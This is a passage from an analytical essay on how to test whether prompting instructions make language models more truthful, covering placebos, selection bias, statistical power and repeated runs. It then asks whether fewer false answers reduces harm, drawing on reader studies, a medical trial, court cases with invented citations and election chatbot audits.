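Naboulsi's result suggests that the citation instruction in HalluHard may have caused some of the false references there. Part of the increase Naboulsi found is unsurprising, since a model that gives no references can't invent any. Web search would probably make the effect smaller.

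### Worked examples

Worked examples can raise a score whatever their structure, so Nguyen and colleagues used the same examples with and without tags. They also tested whether the tags had to be correct by leaving those in the example questions in place and moving those in the example answers to random phrases. A tag on "6 hours yesterday" in the question might then match one on unrelated words in the answer. Across four models, accuracy fell by 2.13 points but stayed 1.21 points above ordinary step-by-step prompting. The full gain on these tasks was therefore about 3.3 points, and roughly a third of it didn't depend on correct tags in the example answers.

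The test doesn't fully separate grounding from format, though. The question tags were still correct, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models may have tagged their own answers correctly despite the bad examples. If so, some of the remaining 1.21 points came from grounding.

With scrambled examples, accuracy fell by 9.93 points on AQUA, a set of algebra questions, but by only 0.5 on two other datasets. The researchers think the scrambled examples made models less likely to use tags on AQUA. If so, much of the fall there came from missing tags rather than wrong ones. A stricter test would also scramble the question tags and count how many tags in the model's answers were correct.

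Scrambled tags are a placebo because they keep the form of the instruction but remove the content that is supposed to help. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses a placebo with models that repair their own code. It keeps the layout of the repair prompt but removes the information about the error, or substitutes an error from a different task. A similar placebo for Chain-of-Verification would give the model questions and answers about an unrelated draft. If accuracy improved as much with the placebo as with the real check, the content of the check could not be the reason.

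A placebo can have effects of its own, however. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model was less accurate when it read several candidate solutions before solving a problem than when it started afresh. A placebo made of solutions to unrelated problems, matched for length, caused much of the same loss. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers in the placebo condition matched an answer from one of those unrelated solutions, so the model may often have been copying them. Researchers need to check how a model uses a placebo before they treat it as neutral.

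### A prompt chosen for its score

Researchers often try several wordings and report the best. Suppose four prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 25 questions. The standard error of each score is about 9 points. If the four results were independent, the highest score would on average be about 9 points above the true accuracy. Testing all four prompts on the same questions reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

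Zhang and Zhang report results for two prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B. On 30 problems, the model got 27 right when asked for concise reasoning and 24 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. On the other 470, it got 322 right with the concise request and 339 with step-by-step prompting. Anyone who had chosen a prompt based on the first 30 problems would have picked the one that did worse on the rest.

Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, selected their step-by-step prompt in this way, from three or four variants tried on 20 to 30 samples per dataset. They then combined it with retrieved documents and also tested self-checking methods, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1. Each dataset supplied 500 test items. The best results were:

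- an 11% hallucination rate on HaluEval, both for step-by-step reasoning with retrieved documents and for self-verification
- about 90% accuracy for self-verification on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia
- about 80% for self-verification on TruthfulQA

The choice of prompt probably didn't inflate these results much, because the variants performed about equally well and the researchers chose the standard "Let's think step by step". But they also tuned the number of documents, the randomness of the model's output and the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and they don't say whether the tuning samples were separate from the 500 test items.

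The more serious problem is that their self-verification prompt contained the correct answer. A model given the correct answer should easily reject a wrong draft, so these scores don't show that a model can find its own errors. Their self-consistency method also compared each of nine attempts with the correct answer before taking a vote. The HaluEval result for step-by-step reasoning with documents avoids this fault, but the documents came from a dataset field that supports the correct answer, so the result shows what a model can do when given the right evidence.

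### Wording and choice of model

A held-out test set can show that a prompt works on new questions, but the same technique may fail when it is worded differently. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much assertive framing sways a model's answers and found effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points for three families of prompts. In a smaller test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

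Repeating the same prompt won't show whether a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to rank genes from the same data using two similar prompts. Some models gave very stable answers when each prompt was repeated, but chose substantially different genes for the two prompts.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent judge prompts changed which answer the judge preferred overall in 5 of 20 cases. A trial should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed and test each instruction in several wordings.

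The same instruction can also help one model and hurt another. Zhang and Zhang tested Chain of Draft, which asks for very short reasoning steps, on 120 problems. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, it raised Phi's score from 83 to 98 but lowered Qwen's from 88 to 56.

### More declining

An instruction can raise the accuracy of the answers a model gives just by making it decline the hardest questions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions with the old prompt and gets 63 right, or 70%. With the new prompt, it answers 60 and gets 48 right, or 80%. To compare the prompts at equal coverage, a researcher would take the 60 old-prompt answers in which the model was most confident. If 48 of those were right, the new instruction did no better than a confidence cut-off.

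This comparison needs a confidence measure that ranks answers reasonably well, because a poor one makes the old prompt look worse than it is. The researcher should use the same measure for both prompts and also report how many answers were right, wrong and declined.

Some test questions should have no correct answer, so that declining is sometimes the right response. A third of Naboulsi's questions ask for a source that doesn't exist, which Naboulsi confirmed by searching databases of papers and court cases. Another third ask for real but obscure sources. A model that declines both kinds equally often may be declining anything unfamiliar, while one that declines mainly the first kind is better at telling nonexistent sources from obscure ones.

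Permission to decline affects some models much more than others. Naboulsi's models almost never declined, even when the prompt allowed it. In a study of frontier models that Naboulsi cites, such prompts raised the rate of declining from 0% to 27.3%. A researcher therefore has to measure coverage for every model rather than assume it stayed the same.

### Chance

When two prompts are tested on the same questions, only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose a new instruction is tested on 400 questions, where it fixes 30 wrong answers and breaks 20 right ones. Accuracy rises by 10 answers, or 2.5 percentage points. The other 350 questions don't help compare the prompts, because both prompts got them right or both got them wrong.

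McNemar's test asks how surprising a 30–20 split would be if fixes and breaks were equally likely. With $f$ fixes and $b$ breaks, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(f-b)^2}{f+b} = \frac{(30-20)^2}{30+20} = 2.0$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.16. If the instruction made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in six. An exact version of the test gives 0.20. Neither value is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

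That doesn't show that the instruction failed, because the test is too small. Let $p_f$ and $p_b$ be the shares of questions that the instruction fixes and breaks, here 0.075 and 0.05. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_f+p_b)}{(p_f-p_b)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.125}{0.025^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The power is only about 29% with 400 questions and about 52% with all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The gains that small tests detect are also too large. If 50 of the 400 answers change, a gain must be at least 3.5 points to be significant, so any significant gain would be larger than a true gain of 2.5 points.

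Running many comparisons makes a false positive more likely. With 15 independent comparisons between equally good prompts, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 54%. Zhang and Zhang adjusted for this with the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. On 500 problems with Gemma 3 4B, a prompt that included a check beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 4.0 points, but the gain was not significant after the correction (p = 0.106).

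Counting fixes and breaks also shows changes that don't appear in the total scores. With Qwen, another of their prompts scored 88 out of 120, the same as step-by-step prompting, but it fixed ten answers and broke ten others.

### Repeated runs

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind researchers built to measure this. It has 544 easy text and image prompts in groups of four, each with an original prompt and close variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

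The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated attempts and variants. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The five models solved every group at least once, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently.

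These figures don't directly measure how often models are inconsistent about facts. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the results show that a score of 97% on one run can hide a good deal of variation.

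In a comparison of prompts, run-to-run variation changes some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, regardless of the instruction. These changes tend to cancel out, so McNemar's test is still valid, but they make a real gain harder to detect. Averaging several runs per question reduces the noise, but it isn't a substitute for more questions, because ten runs of one question only show how the instruction works on that question.

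Setting a model's randomness to zero may not stop its results from varying between runs. Zhang and Zhang did this and compared full and concise reasoning three times on the same 60 problems. With the 2,048-token limit, the concise request gained 8, 11 and 14 answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison, the standard deviation across five runs ranged from 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the model and prompt. The 1.21 points that remained after scrambling are about that size.

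### A convincing trial

A trial of a grounded, step-by-step instruction would be convincing if the researchers did the following:

1. **Fix the questions and the analysis in advance.** Use at least 1,600 factual questions that played no part in writing the prompts, and more if the expected gain is below 2.5 points. Add a separate set of questions with no correct answer.
2. **Compare three prompts.** Test an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the new instruction and a placebo with the same layout but scrambled tags, sources or checks. Use the same worked examples and the same documents in all three, and never include the correct answer.
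3. **Match the length.** Set the same token limit for every prompt, high enough that answers rarely get cut off, and make the placebo answers about as long as the real ones.
4. **Vary the wording and the model.** Write each instruction in at least three ways and test it on several models, including a current one.
5. **Repeat every run.** Run each prompt about five times and average the results for each question before comparing prompts.
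6. **Grade blind.** Hide from the graders which prompt produced each answer, and have people check a sample from each.
7. **Report the full result.** Give the right, wrong and declined answers, the fixes and breaks, and the comparison at equal coverage. Correct the significance tests for the number of comparisons.

The main comparison should be between the new instruction and the placebo. If the new instruction does better than the ordinary prompt but not the placebo, its length or layout could have caused the gain, though it may still be worth using.

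## Does a gain in truthfulness mean less harm?

A trial like that would show whether an instruction makes a model's answers more accurate, but not whether it reduces harm to people, because a false answer usually does harm only when someone believes it and acts on it.

A large fall in false answers very probably reduces harm. A small one may not, because the same instruction can make the remaining false answers more convincing. In a study of 63 people, readers accepted many more wrong answers when the facts behind them were highlighted. This result, combined with the models' accuracy, implies that readers would believe about 58 false answers per 1,000 with highlights and 41 without, even though the models make fewer errors when they tag facts. Evidence from medicine, courts and elections shows how people come to rely on false answers, but very little of it covers what happened to those people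 afterwards.

### Harm as a product

One way to estimate the expected harm from a model's false answers is to multiply five quantities:

$$H = N \times p_{\text{false}} \times p_{\text{believed}} \times p_{\text{acted on}} \times S$$

$N$ is the number of times people use the model, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the chance that an answer is false. $p_{\text{believed}}$ is the chance that the user believes a false answer, and $p_{\text{acted on}}$ is the chance that a user who believes it also acts on it. $S$ is the average harm when a user acts on a false answer.

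Suppose people ask a model a million questions and 5% of the answers are false. That makes 50,000 false answers. If users believe 40% of them and act on a quarter of the ones they believe, they act on 5,000 false answers. At an average cost of £20 each, the total harm is £100,000.

A truthfulness benchmark measures only $p_{\text{false}}$, and only on its own mix of questions, which differs from what people normally ask.

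The mix of errors matters because some do much more harm than others. Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024), in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, point out that a false answer to a nonsensical question is less worrying than one to a sincere question, and that errors in healthcare may be far more worrying than errors elsewhere. For example, a model might give 20 false answers to quiz questions and 10 about drug doses. If a new instruction cuts the quiz errors to 5 but raises the dose errors to 12, total errors fall by 43%, from 30 to 17. But if a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a wrong quiz answer, total harm rises by 18%.

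The formula also leaves out the benefit of correct answers. Readers lose that benefit when they wrongly reject a true answer or get "I don't know" from a model that could have answered correctly.

### The case for optimism

If the other four factors stay the same, harm falls in proportion to false answers, so halving the errors halves the harm whatever values those factors have. Someone who doubts that a more truthful model is safer therefore has to say which of the other factors gets worse, and by how much.

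The chance that a reader believes a false answer can't exceed 100%, which limits how far greater trust can offset a fall in errors. If readers already believe 80% of false answers, cutting errors by more than 20% must reduce the number of false answers they believe, even if they believe every one that remains. Web search has reduced errors on short factual questions by far more than 20%.

Some people who study or use these tools are optimistic too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Velez, a researcher who a year earlier would have told voters to rely on an internet search instead, but who now finds AI tools increasingly accurate. People who had used AI to research their choices told the paper they voted with more confidence. One Californian turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for a single office. Greater confidence doesn't show that the AI's answers were accurate,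 but a voter facing that many candidates might otherwise have chosen almost at random.

Velez's change of mind also shows how use can grow as models improve, since people have more reason to use a model that is usually right. Google says that AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, has 2.5 billion users a month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of false answers rises by half.

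But more use doesn't necessarily mean more harm overall, because people who don't ask a chatbot get their information somewhere else. If that source is worse, switching to the chatbot helps them, even though it gives more false answers in total. It's also hard to say how much of the growth in use comes from better accuracy. Growth in use is therefore a weak reason to doubt that a gain in truthfulness reduces harm. A change in what readers believe is a stronger reason, because an instruction can cause it directly.

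### Highlights make wrong answers more convincing

Nguyen and colleagues tested how readers respond to the tags that their method puts around facts from the question. They took 120 tagged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half right and half wrong, and made two versions of each, one with the tags shown as coloured highlights and one with the tags removed. Each of 63 students judged about ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had two minutes for each.

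Because both groups judged the same answers, any difference comes from the highlights. Readers with highlights were about 24% faster, taking 47 seconds on average instead of 62. They accepted 84.48% of the right answers, compared with 78.82% for readers of plain text. But they also accepted 45.17% of the wrong answers, compared with 27.79%.

One of the wrong answers suggests why. A passage about an American football game mentions field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, and a 37-yard one that ended the game. The question asks how many field goals the kicker made in that quarter. The model highlighted the first two and answered two instead of three. Highlights direct readers to what the model noticed, so here they drew attention away from the third field goal.

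Tags also raise the models' average accuracy from 85.41% to 87.24%. A rough estimate of the combined effect is the error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that readers believed. The last column is for a model that uses tags, but software removes them before anyone sees the answer.

| Per 1,000 answers | Ordinary step-by-step | Tags shown as highlights | Tags hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
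| Wrong answers | 146 | 128 | 128 |
| Wrong answers believed | 41 | 58 | 35 |
| Right answers accepted | 673 | 737 | 688 |
| Answers judged correctly | 779 | 807 | 780 |

With highlights, the models make 12.5% fewer errors but readers believe 42% more of them. For the number of believed errors to stay the same, the error rate would have to fall by

$$1 - \frac{0.2779}{0.4517} \approx 38\%$$

That would mean an accuracy of about 91% instead of 87.24%.

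Readers' overall judgement still improves, because most answers are right and highlights help readers accept those. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average improvement of 3.33 points across their models and datasets. Per 1,000 answers, highlights lead readers to accept about 64 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. They therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as accepting a right one is helpful.

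The trade-off also gets worse as the model gets less accurate. If the model's accuracy stays the same, these figures imply that highlights improve readers' overall judgement only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. By Nguyen and colleagues' estimates, highlights would lower readers' accuracy by about two points on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that their models often got wrong.

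Hiding the tags from readers avoids the problem, because the model still becomes more accurate by writing them, while readers who don't see them don't gain the extra trust. In this estimate, readers believe the fewest errors under this option of the three. However, they lose the time that visible tags would save them and the help those tags give with right answers.

### How reliable the estimate is

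The estimate combines accuracies averaged over 17 datasets with results from readers who saw answers from only two. Half of the answers they judged were wrong, which may have made them unusually suspicious. People who use a model that is right 87% of the time would probably check it less carefully, with or without highlights.

The readers also varied a lot in how well they caught wrong answers. The standard deviation was about 30 points with highlights and 22 without. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 31 points. At the low end of that range, readers would believe about as many errors with highlights as without. The 5.66-point benefit on right answers could easily be due to chance, so the improvement in overall judgement is less certain than the harm.

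When a reader exceeded the two-minute limit, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect". Readers of plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look better at catching errors and worse at accepting right answers. Timeouts probably aren't the main explanation, though. Even if they explained the whole gap on right answers, they would explain only about 3 of the 17 points on wrong answers, assuming they were equally common on both.

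Readers also could not look anything up, and they were judging arithmetic and reading comprehension, where the necessary facts are all on the screen. A false claim about the world is harder to catch without looking it up, so the exact figures of 41 and 58 don't deserve much weight. The study does show that an instruction can lower the error rate while raising the chance that readers believe an error, and that a two-point gain in accuracy is too small to offset a large change in trust.

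### Longer explanations and honest doubt

Like highlights, length is a feature of grounded, step-by-step answers that can increase trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this effect of length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers from three models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

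People were poor at judging which answers were likely to be wrong. When they read the models' normal explanations, their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about likely errors, but very little of it reached the reader.

A second experiment varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

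Most of the instructions in the earlier experiments have this problem because they lengthen the answer. If users see the extra text, some of their additional trust may be unrelated to accuracy. Many products hide or shorten the model's reasoning, which should reduce the effect.

Stated doubt worked much better. People trusted an answer less when it included "I am not sure" and more when it was worded as certain. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An instruction that made the stated doubt accurate could therefore reduce the share of false answers that people believe, even if the model made just as many errors.

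However, matching the model's wording to its confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments. Most participants knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

A warning helps only if the reader can act on it. The participants had no better source, so knowing that the model was probably wrong didn't tell them what was right. Someone at home can search the web or ring a pharmacist, so a warning should help them more.

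Outside experiments, people may not notice warnings. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or assume the system knows better.

### Medical decisions

The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot's answers comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios describing symptoms and treated the symptoms as their own. For each scenario, they named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

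The researchers gave some participants one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of these users of naming one. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, a rate not significantly different from the control group's.

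The conversations show where the right answers got lost:

| Named a relevant condition (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Some right answers were lost because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. About half of the remaining right answers were lost because users didn't adopt them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% of conditions correct, so users could not reliably pick out the good suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

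This loss greatly limits how much a more truthful model could have helped. If the models had named a relevant condition every time they saw the full scenario, instead of 94.9% of the time, users' success rate would have risen from about 34.5% to 36%, assuming the same share was still lost in conversation. If users had instead adopted every relevant condition that came up in conversation, their success rate would have roughly doubled.

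Small changes in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages to the model. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A benchmark with only one wording of each question would not detect this inconsistency.

Benchmarks predicted users' results poorly. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20% among users. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real participants did, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to theirs.

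Command R+ searches the web before it answers, so it provides a limited test of grounding. Its users did no better than the other two models' users. The three models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that search is useless, but access to sources did not solve the problems in the conversation.

The trial's participants made decisions about written scenarios rather than their own illnesses, so it didn't measure any effect on health. Real patients know their symptoms better and have more reason to be careful. The models date from 2024, and current ones may produce better follow-up questions. Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers have since built medical systems that do much better when tested without users, but Bean's results are a reason not to assume that people using those systems also do much better.

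Most other medical evidence covers only the answers, not their effects on patients. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit that rated chatbots' answers to health questions. The headline figure is alarming, but the audit can't show how many people would have believed the problematic answers or what they would have done.

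### Invented cases in court

Court records, unlike most sources, show each step from a false answer to the harm it caused. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over an injury on a flight, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers involved and their firm $5,000.

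Here a model gave false answers, a professional believed and acted on them, and a definite penalty followed. The self-check also failed in the way checks from memory often do. But even in this case the harm to the client is hard to measure, because the judge dismissed the lawsuit for coming too late, so the invented cases did not decide it.

Many similar filings have followed. They prove that this kind of harm happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings contain accurate AI research. Known cases could rise because models have become less truthful, because more lawyers use them, or because judges have started checking. The first explanation is unlikely, given how much models have improved.

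Courts also catch an invented case much more easily than a real case that doesn't support the argument, because the other side can't find the invented one. Web search made GPT-5.2 fail less often on HalluHard's research questions, but the share of its failures in which a real source didn't support the claim rose from 63% to 88%.

If the same happens with legal research, lawyers who use search will submit fewer false claims, but the remaining ones will be harder to catch. Known cases of invented citations could then fall faster than the harm from false claims. This is speculative, and HalluHard's results for legal questions were mixed, but it's a good reason not to treat a fall in detected fabrications as an equal fall in harm.

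### Elections and news

Election questions are a useful test because a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. States United's *AI and Elections* describes how a voter who relies on information from the wrong year, state or source could miss a deadline, send in an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place.

A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterms in November 2026. By late October, it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

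*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of an NPR story, reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in October. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline, so fewer than half of the faulty answers could cause harm in an obvious way. Error rates ranged from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, with Microsoft's Copilot at one in four. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

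ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found the same gap between faulty and harmful answers. In its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but ISD judged that only 12% could meaningfully mislead someone. In Britain, the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of answers about elections, including a wrong election date and invented scandals, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The three tests used different questions and definitions, so their percentages aren't comparable.

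These tests come closer to measuring real harm than TruthfulQA does, because they use questions that voters ask and two of them include an attempt to judge severity. But they don't measure whether anyone believes or acts on an answer. In one example from the NPR story, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. That error would hurt only someone who had not yet registered, relied on Claude and waited. Even then, Michigan allows in-person registration through election day, so a voter who found out in time could still have voted.

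News questions are harder because the correct information may be only a few hours old. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims its reporters were about to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. When the charity asked again after publishing its articles, some models gave corrected answers citing them, while others repeated the error.

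One error shows a weakness in grounded instructions. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An instruction to cite sources did not help in this case, and the links may have made the claim more convincing.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. It also chose questions about false claims already spreading online, so the questions were unusually difficult. OpenAI and Google objected that the trial used developer interfaces instead of the products most people use, and Google said some of the Gemini models were out of date.

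Full Fact has since started a more systematic test, which puts the same questions to chatbots every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of this test and 22 questions. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave old rules as current, or described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer is true for only some readers, so a single true-or-false score can't show who would be harmed.

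More access to information doesn't always help either. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that the rate of false information in NewsGuard's tests of how chatbots respond to known false claims doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. During that year, developers gave the chatbots web search and made them decline to answer less often. Both changes made some answers more accurate, but they also led the chatbots to repeat more misinformation. The same update could therefore have raised a score on ordinary factual questions while increasing harm from propaganda.

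### The missing data on outcomes

Each of these sources covers only part of the path from a false answer to harm. Benchmarks and audits measure how often answers are false. Nguyen and Steyvers measured what people believe, and Bean measured what they decide. Court records show some of the consequences, but only in cases that someone noticed. No study here follows the same people from a change in the model's instructions to what happened to them afterwards.

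A developer could run such a study by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in the instruction. With users' consent, researchers could then check other records to see whether people who asked about voter registration registered in time, and ask people with health questions a few weeks later whether they had sought care and what a doctor had found. The study would also need to count people who gave up because the chatbot declined to answer, since that can do harm too.

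A trial that measures harm would have to be large because serious outcomes are rare. Suppose 1% of users miss a deadline because of a false answer, and a better instruction cuts that to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most academic studies are far smaller, but that many people would be a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

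In the meantime, smaller datasets would help. Courts could record how many filings used AI, so that researchers could work out how often it leads to invented citations. Developers could publish how often users open the sources that a chatbot cites, and whether they do so more often when the answer is wrong. Anyone testing a new instruction could show readers a sample of the answers and report how many false ones they believe. Sixty-three participants were enough for Nguyen and colleagues to find a problem that their accuracy scores had not shown.
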